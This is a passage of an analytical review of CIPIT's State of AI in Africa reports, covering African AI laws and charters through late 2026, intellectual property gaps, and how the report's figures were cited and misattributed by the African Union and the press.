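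CIPIT's most specific proposal for regulation, in its recommendation on ethics and human rights, is to give national regulators the power to audit AI systems in public services, particularly in policing, education and healthcare. An auditor could, for example, check how often Kampala's cameras misidentify people. CIPIT doesn't say how governments would find the staff, and Onunwa and Shehu report that few African regulators have the technical capacity to audit algorithms.

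### Laws and bills in late 2026

CIPIT wrote in 2025 that no African country had passed an AI act. Onunwa and Shehu note, however, that Mauritius has had binding rules on AI-based financial advice since 2021. The rules cover only investment services, but the 2023 report should have mentioned them as an exception to the "largely unregulated" picture.

Progress on general AI laws has been slow, and no African country appears to have one in force. Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled drafts by June 2026, according to allAfrica. In early December, a Kenyan Senate committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, because, it said, legislation should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). Kenya has had a national AI strategy since March 2025, so the committee evidently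 doesn't think a strategy is enough of a basis for a law.

South Africa is redrafting its national AI policy while members of parliament consider a dedicated AI act. In *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, Whitehead (2026) reports that officials told Parliament's communications committee in November they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft.

Other governments have adopted charters or set up institutions. Libya's Government of National Unity announced an AI ethics charter in June 2026 (Whitehead, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*, 2026). Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026). CIPIT cited these two countries in 2023 for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and ethical principles alone are unlikely to stop either. Rwanda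 has approved a national AI agency (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026). The agency could do more than a charter if the government lets it inspect AI systems.

A country can score well in Onunwa and Shehu's ranking without binding rules. They scored countries out of 24 on twelve criteria covering policy design, implementation, accountability and external engagement. Egypt and Ethiopia scored 20, and Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa scored 19. None of the five had a general AI law, and South Africa's policy framework was still a draft. Countries also earned points for budgets, projects, partnerships and foreign investment, so the total is a better measure of government activity than of regulation. Small differences in score shouldn't be given much weight, since only three points separate Egypt from Ghana.

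CIPIT's 2026 report identifies intellectual property as another regulatory gap. It reviews the continental strategy and seven national documents, from Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Nigeria, Zambia, Kenya and Lesotho. None settles whether copyright protects what an AI system produces, whether anyone can patent an AI-generated invention, or whether developers need a licence for training data collected from the web. Lesotho and Côte d'Ivoire come closest, because both plan to update their laws to cover AI-generated works. Kenya's government intends to measure progress by counting AI-related patents, trademarks and copyrights, but its intellectual property office had issued no guidance on AI.

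CIPIT chose these documents because they already dealt with intellectual property or related reforms. This selection strengthens its main finding, since strategies that ignore the subject are even less likely to answer the hard questions. It also means the review can't show how many African strategies take intellectual property seriously. In the conclusion, CIPIT refers to thirteen national documents, although it analysed seven.

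CIPIT argues that non-binding strategies can still lead to laws by putting a problem on the agenda and creating commitments that the public can hold ministries to. It cites as a precedent the African Commission's 2013 model law on access to information, which influenced later national statutes. But unlike a model law, most of these strategies contain only aims and no clauses that a parliament could adopt. The *State of intellectual property governance of artificial intelligence in Africa Report* (2026), from the University of Pretoria and Penguide Advisory, covers existing copyright, trademark and patent law in ten countries as well as their AI strategies. This makes it more useful to a developer who needs to know whether training a model on local newspapers currently requires the publishers' permission.

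## Who has cited and used the report

Journalists, industry researchers and the African Union have cited CIPIT's report or credited CIPIT for data. The most prominent credit is in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), but it is probably a mix-up with another report. There is little evidence that either edition changed a government's policy.

### Press summaries

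NGO Pulse, a South African site for non-profit organisations, published an early summary, *Report urges continent to ‘think strategically’ and develop ‘African AI’* (2023), on 31 May, nine days after the date on CIPIT's web page. It repeated the figure of more than 2,400 AI organisations and the warning that AI is "largely unregulated", but left out the finding that most African countries had not widely adopted AI. On adoption, it said only that Africa was embracing AI and "showing no signs of slowing down", which is a much rosier picture than the report gives.

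CIPIT is partly responsible for the omission. The executive summary of its May text opens with the same upbeat claim and doesn't mention low adoption, which comes up only in the introduction. Anyone who works from the summary will miss it. Digital Business Africa's *Addressing the gaps and challenges to unlock the full potential of AI*, for example, reprints text from the summary.

Coverage of the 2025 edition was more balanced on this point. Biometric Update's *Report urges Africa to close digital infrastructure gaps as AI adoption grows*, from June 2025, opens by contrasting countries that are advancing rapidly with others that lag behind. It names Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as the leaders, but CIPIT's executive summary lists Ghana instead of Egypt. Biometric Update may have taken its list from a passage on investment, because it also reports that four countries account for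 about 83% of AI start-up funding. The list is plausible, since AI Media Group's 2022 report names the same four countries as dominant.

### Library copies and research

IDRC keeps a copy of CIPIT's 2023 report in its digital library and catalogues it as a "Workshop Report", which fits a text that grew out of a conference. CommBox, another document library, lists the 2025 edition. Funders routinely archive the work they pay for, so the IDRC copy doesn't show that anyone has read the report. *Rethinking Ownership* (2026), a policy brief that cites the 2025 edition, is also by CIPIT, so it isn't evidence of outside use.

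AfriLabs, a network of African innovation hubs, published *AI Startups Mapping in Africa* in May 2024 with Gates Foundation funding. The study cites the 2023 report for the claim that AI used in Africa tends to come from elsewhere and often fits local cultures and infrastructure poorly. CIPIT does argue this, but the citation is one of seven for the same sentence, and the study would have lost little without it.

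The reference list gives the report's author as "Law, Information Technology", apparently because citation software mistook the end of CIPIT's full name for a person's name. The report therefore appears in the text as "Law 2023", which a search for "CIPIT" or "Strathmore" would miss. *Ethical Horizons*, a study of African AI policy also from May 2024, has the same error. A stray file path in *Ethical Horizons* includes a folder called "AfriLabs", so the two lists almost certainly came from one collection of references. The studies are therefore better counted as one group of researchers finding the report than as two. Neither is a journal article, so they provide little evidence of how academics have received CIPIT's work.

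### The African Union documents

In its overview of AI on the continent, the African Union cites CIPIT data for "more than 2,400 organisations working on AI innovation", 41% of them start-ups. It also names CIPIT as the source of a chart that divides the organisations by country. The passage has no footnote and doesn't name a report.

The 2023 report can't be the source of all these figures. It contains the 2,400, but not the 41% or any breakdown by country. AI Media Group's 2022 report, the source of the 2,400, has both. *Why Africa has no other choice but to embrace Artificial Intelligence* (Oloruntade, 2022) published its country figures in November 2022, listing 726 AI companies in South Africa, 456 in Nigeria, 246 in Egypt and 204 in Kenya. Nineteen of the twenty values in the African Union's chart match Oloruntade's list, in the same order. The remaining value is 115, where Oloruntade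 gives 125 for Ghana.

AI Media Group and CIPIT gave their reports almost the same title, so someone working on the strategy probably credited the wrong one. The drafters may well have read CIPIT's report too, since their list of industries resembles CIPIT's. Or CIPIT may have republished AI Media Group's figures elsewhere, and the African Union found them there. Either way, the figures are not CIPIT's own data.

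The African Union also presents the figures as a sign that the AI industry is growing, but a single count can't show growth. *AI could expand Africa's economy by a staggering $1.5 trillion by 2030*, an article on AI Media Group's report, describes the 41% as "startups with less than ten employees", but the strategy leaves out their size. A ten-year-old consultancy with two employees would also have fewer than ten, but few people would call it a start-up.

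The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, also cites CIPIT, but for earlier work. Its white paper *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024) is dated April 2024 on its cover and June 2023 inside, so the agency probably drafted most of it before the 2023 report came out. The white paper cites CIPIT for a count of 213 AI applications in about 33 sectors in 2021, most of them in corporate services, health, agriculture, business intelligence and education. Fintech, one of the four leading sectors in the 2023 report, isn't among those five. The 2023 report doesn't discuss the difference, which may reflect new sector definitions or a change in the market.

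These two documents are a small sample, and national strategies such as Kenya's and Nigeria's could also cite the report. Even a correct citation wouldn't prove that the report had influence. The African Union cites CIPIT as background, and its fifteen action areas, which include governance, data and skills, would make just as much sense if Africa had 240 AI organisations.

A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, because an official can pick up an argument at a conference and use it without a footnote. Similar arguments are weak evidence of influence. The strategy warns that AI from other regions is likely to "lack contextual relevance, particularly in terms of cultural and infrastructural factors". That is close to CIPIT's view, but the wording is nearly identical to a sentence in *AI Startups Mapping in Africa*, published two months earlier. The drafters probably took it from that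 study or from a source that both used. Better evidence would be a submission from CIPIT to the drafters followed by a change in the draft, or an official's own account.

### Direct contact with officials

CIPIT has a more direct route to policymakers through its conference. The second conference, COSAA 2025, took place in Nairobi on 3 and 4 June 2025. CIPIT's programme, *COSAA 2025* (2025), lists Mary Kerema, Kenya's secretary for ICT, e-government and the digital economy, among the opening speakers. The first panel was about Kenya's national AI strategy, which the government had launched in March. The panel could therefore influence how Kenya carries out the strategy, but not its content.

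*The 2nd Conference on the State of Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Mikioni, 2025) reports that much of the discussion concerned intellectual property. Speakers asked whether Western ideas of invention and ownership suit knowledge that communities hold in common. Chijioke Okorie, a law professor, argued that the people responsible for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can be liable for what it does and even go to prison. She compared this to companies, which are separate legal persons but whose directors can still be convicted.

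CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence* also describes a policy fellowship that CIPIT set up for regulators, policymakers and other officials. It was to run for four months from March 2025 and cover the basics of AI, ethical frameworks and good regulatory practice. CIPIT preferred applicants who already worked on technology governance, data policy or public sector AI projects. The fellowship may be CIPIT's most promising route to influence, because a fellow could later draft a rule or decide whether a ministry buys an AI system. But CIPIT doesn't name the fellows, report what they did afterwards or say whether they studied the State of AI in Africa Report. The fellowship began before the 2025 edition came out, so at first only the 2023 report would have been available.

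There is less evidence that CIPIT helped draft African Union policy. The continental strategy's named contributors do not include any of the six people on CIPIT's 2023 team or the two managers who guided them. AUDA-NEPAD lists 27 experts and researchers for its white paper, none with a CIPIT affiliation. CIPIT staff could still have contributed informally or through the African Union's online consultations in April 2024.

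CIPIT and the white paper are also linked indirectly. IDRC funded the 2023 report and, according to its *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, also supported the white paper. Kathleen Siminyu, one of the white paper's experts, was a keynote speaker at COSAA 2025. Another of the experts, Chinasa T. Okolo, co-wrote a chapter of *Responsible AI in Africa* that CIPIT cites repeatedly in the 2023 report. African AI policy seems to be a fairly small field in which many of the same people and funders work on different projects, so CIPIT and the African Union could easily reach similar views without either influencing the other.

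CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship* describes its work with two other research groups and African dataset creators to draft the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, a non-government legal text launched in September 2024. Standard open licences apply the same rules to every user, while this one is meant to ensure that local communities benefit when others use their data. Dataset owners can adopt it without new legislation, but it binds only those who choose to use it.

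### How claims changed as others repeated them

The number of organisations is the report's most widely repeated figure, and its meaning has changed as others have repeated it. TechCabal Insights' *African AI Startups*, for example, took the figure from the AfriLabs study.

| Source | Date | Description of the 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Media Group | 2022 | companies that "list AI as a specialty" |
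| CIPIT, 2023 report | May 2023 | "AI organisations" |
| NGO Pulse | May 2023 | "AI organisations" |
| *AI Startups Mapping in Africa* | May 2024 | companies "specializing in AI" |
| TechCabal Insights | 2024 | companies that "specialise in AI" |
| African Union | July 2024 | organisations "working on AI innovation" |
| Biometric Update | June 2025 | organisations "actively involved in AI programs" |

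Most later descriptions claim more than the original and leave out the year of the count, so by 2025 a figure from 2022 looked current. CIPIT gave no source or date for the figure, so those who relied on its report had neither to repeat. The AfriLabs study gives three references, but one is from 2018, four years before AI Media Group's count.

The call for "African AI" has also spread, but the term is still unclear. NGO Pulse used it in its headline but, like CIPIT, didn't define it. In the 2025 edition, CIPIT writes that the continental strategy emphasises "African AI", in quotation marks, but the phrase in the strategy's vision statement is "African-centric AI". The idea is similar, but readers could easily think that the African Union had adopted CIPIT's term.

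The most serious case of a dropped qualification is in CIPIT's own policy brief, which lists Libya's autonomous weapons and Zimbabwe's surveillance alongside microlending apps and then refers to "these exciting developments", although the 2023 report treats the weapons and surveillance as harmful. This was probably careless editing, since the brief goes on to criticise surveillance in Zimbabwe. The brief does keep the finding on adoption, saying that Africa has yet to roll out AI fully in almost every sector. The mistake matters more in the brief because officials are more likely to read it than the full report.

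### Reports with similar titles

The African Union's apparent mix-up is easy to understand, because at least four other reports have similar titles:

- AI Expo Africa's *State of AI in Africa Report*, launched in June 2022, is AI Media Group's market study, aimed at businesses and investors as well as governments.
- *State of AI Regulation in Africa*, by Tsebee and Oloyede (2024) for Tech Hive Advisory and the Center for Law & Innovation, covers only regulation and policy.
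- *The State of AI in Africa: A Landscape Study*, by the Global Center on AI Governance, gives more attention than CIPIT does to open-source AI and to how governments and companies can finance AI.
- *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, by Onunwa and Shehu, scores twenty governments on how far they have put their AI policies into practice.

Confusing them can lead to errors. In March 2024, Tsebee and Oloyede counted five countries with a national AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Ghana, Mauritius and Senegal. In 2023, CIPIT had counted three: Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda. A reader who thought both lists were CIPIT's might conclude that Egypt and Rwanda had abandoned their strategies within a year. Rwanda is missing from the later list only because Tsebee and Oloyede count its document as a policy rather than a strategy.
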